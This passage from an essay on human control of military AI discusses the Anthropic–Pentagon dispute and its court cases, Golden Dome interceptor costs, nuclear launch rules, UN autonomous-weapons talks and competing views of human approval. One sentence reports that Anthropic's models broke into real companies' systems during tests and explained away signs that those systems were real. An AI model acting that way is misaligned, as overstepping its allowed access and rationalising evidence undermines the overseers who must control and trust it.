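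The government argues that elected leaders and officers must control military operations. Heise online's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said command authority does not lie "with a technology company". The practical worry behind this is that an army that has built its planning around one company's model could lose it during a war if the company objects to an operation. Trump's June order therefore requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that many people read this as a response to the dispute.

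*Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Berg, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the designation retaliation for its refusal. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it. This argument is strong against the ban on unrelated business, which goes far beyond choosing another supplier, but weaker against the worry about dependence, because Claude was already part of Maven by then.

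The courts have ruled differently. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that a California judge blocked the measures on 26 March and that the government appealed. In a separate case under a different supply chain law, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined in April to suspend the designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. On 25 September the same court ruled for the government, with one judge dissenting. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still going on in November.

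Neither Anthropic nor the government would set a standard of human control by winning. If Anthropic wins, other companies can still sell models for the uses it refused. If the government wins, "any lawful use" will include autonomous weapons, which the law allows. Anthropic's later findings support its caution, since its models broke into real companies' systems during tests and explained away signs that the systems were real.

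### Golden Dome

The plan closest to SDI is Golden Dome, the missile defense that Trump ordered in January 2025. The order calls for large numbers of orbiting interceptors that can hit missiles in the boost phase. It does not specify who would authorize them to fire, but section 224 would still require a person to decide, regardless of what the Pentagon's directive allows.

That decision has a price in satellites. In Carter's example, a rocket that can fire as soon as the sensors have a track can reach an MX-type missile 750 kilometers away. If a person takes a minute to decide, the reach falls to 450 kilometers. The area a satellite can cover shrinks with the square of its reach, so keeping the same number of interceptors within range would take

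*(750 / 450)² ≈ 2.8*

times as many satellites. Faster rockets would reduce the penalty, and faster-burning missiles would increase it. Either way, anyone trying to bring down the cost of Golden Dome will be tempted to shorten the human decision, or to argue that arming the defense during a crisis is decision enough.

Testing has not become much easier either. Engineers can try single interceptors in orbit against a test missile, as they could have with Brilliant Pebbles, but they still cannot rehearse the defense against a large attack by Russia or China.

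### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

Governments have come closest to agreement about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. This was a statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to verify compliance. The Senate committee's draft would write the principle into US law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

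Hardly anyone objects to that rule, partly because it requires little change. People also made the decisions in 1979 and 1980, and the danger came from false information on their screens. The draft does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore comply fully with the draft while making the final decision alone, based on a warning and a list of options that software had prepared.

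Diplomats have discussed other autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and the UN had aimed for a binding treaty against fully autonomous ones by 2026. Tan reported in July 2026 that states had not met the core goals, partly because they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The main forum works by consensus, so any large military power can block a text. About 30 countries want a ban. The United States does not support one and instead wrote a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

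Even close allies use different words for human control. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, compares Britain's policy, which refers to "appropriate human oversight", with NATO's principles, which require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favor of meaningful human control. The British phrase could be stricter or looser than the American one, depending on what an officer has to do before the weapon fires.

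### Approval, supervision or better conditions

Besides the risk of error, people who want strict human approval can point out that having a person approve each attack limits the number of attacks, so one wrong assumption does less damage before somebody notices. Approval also creates a record of who authorized each attack, which Senator Tsongas wanted in 1984. But a crew facing 20 missiles cannot approve 20 shots one by one, and a drone cannot receive approval if the enemy has jammed its radio.

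Supporters of supervised autonomy start from those cases. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, argues that talk of keeping people "in the loop" suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, for instance, once it has been fired. On this view, the judgment that matters is the commander's decision, before launch, about where and when to use the weapon. That is convincing for a weapon that flies for a minute over a battlefield the commander has just seen. It is less convincing for one that searches for hours, because the longer it searches, the more the battlefield may have changed. The argument also leaves out the supervisors at Patriot consoles, who had the formal power to stop the machine but very little chance of knowing when to use that power.

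A third view is that both camps argue too much about wording. Human control worked at Pearl Harbor because staff officers had hours to think, knew the fleet independently of the program, and could reject its advice without trouble. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* turned the firing key himself, but he had known of the aircraft for only about four minutes and depended on one stream of mistaken reports. The Pentagon could write conditions like those at Pearl Harbor into its rules, for example by requiring a second source of information before a strike, or by counting how often officers reject a recommendation. Such a count would show that officers were not really checking targets if, for instance, they rejected one in 10,000 from a program known to be wrong one time in ten.

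The record supports this third view, though the view has weaknesses of its own. No rule can create more time against a missile that burns out in three minutes, and an official who says that conditions matter more than approval may be looking for a way to drop approval. An officer cannot refuse an attack that nobody asks him to approve, so the conditions are best treated as additions to a required decision. The senators' draft partly does this, with provisions for records, near-miss reports and a study of whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills, but it sets no minimum for time or independent information.

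### What the 1980s cannot tell us

SDI would have made one enormous decision, perhaps once in history, while much of today's military AI makes or shapes thousands of small ones. A cheap drone that attacks the wrong truck is a tragedy for the people in it, but the error does not disable a country's defenses, and engineers can correct the program before the next flight. The danger now comes more from the number of decisions than from any single one. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 2027 and supply cheap unmanned weapons on a large scale, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Requiring a person to approve every shot would be a far heavier burden with thousands of drones than with one missile shield.

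The technology also has different owners now. In the 1980s, the military paid for most academic computer science, and DARPA chose what its contractors would build. When Parnas objected, he could resign and publish his reasons, but the program went on without him. Anthropic could withhold a product that the Pentagon had come to depend on, and it has income from customers outside the military, which Parnas's fellow researchers never had. An unelected private company therefore has some say over the use of force, which is the reasonable part of the government's complaint. It also means that an objection can have influence before a weapon is built, which CPSR's members rarely achieved.

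Finally, nobody designed a language model to pick targets. DARPA's planners could say what the fleet system was for and could have listed the cases it had to handle. Claude was sold for writing, programming and office work before it was joined to Maven, and the same model still does all of these. The Pentagon can test it on the lists it produces, but the directive's review begins when someone proposes to build a weapon, and a general-purpose model can reach the same officers through an ordinary software purchase.
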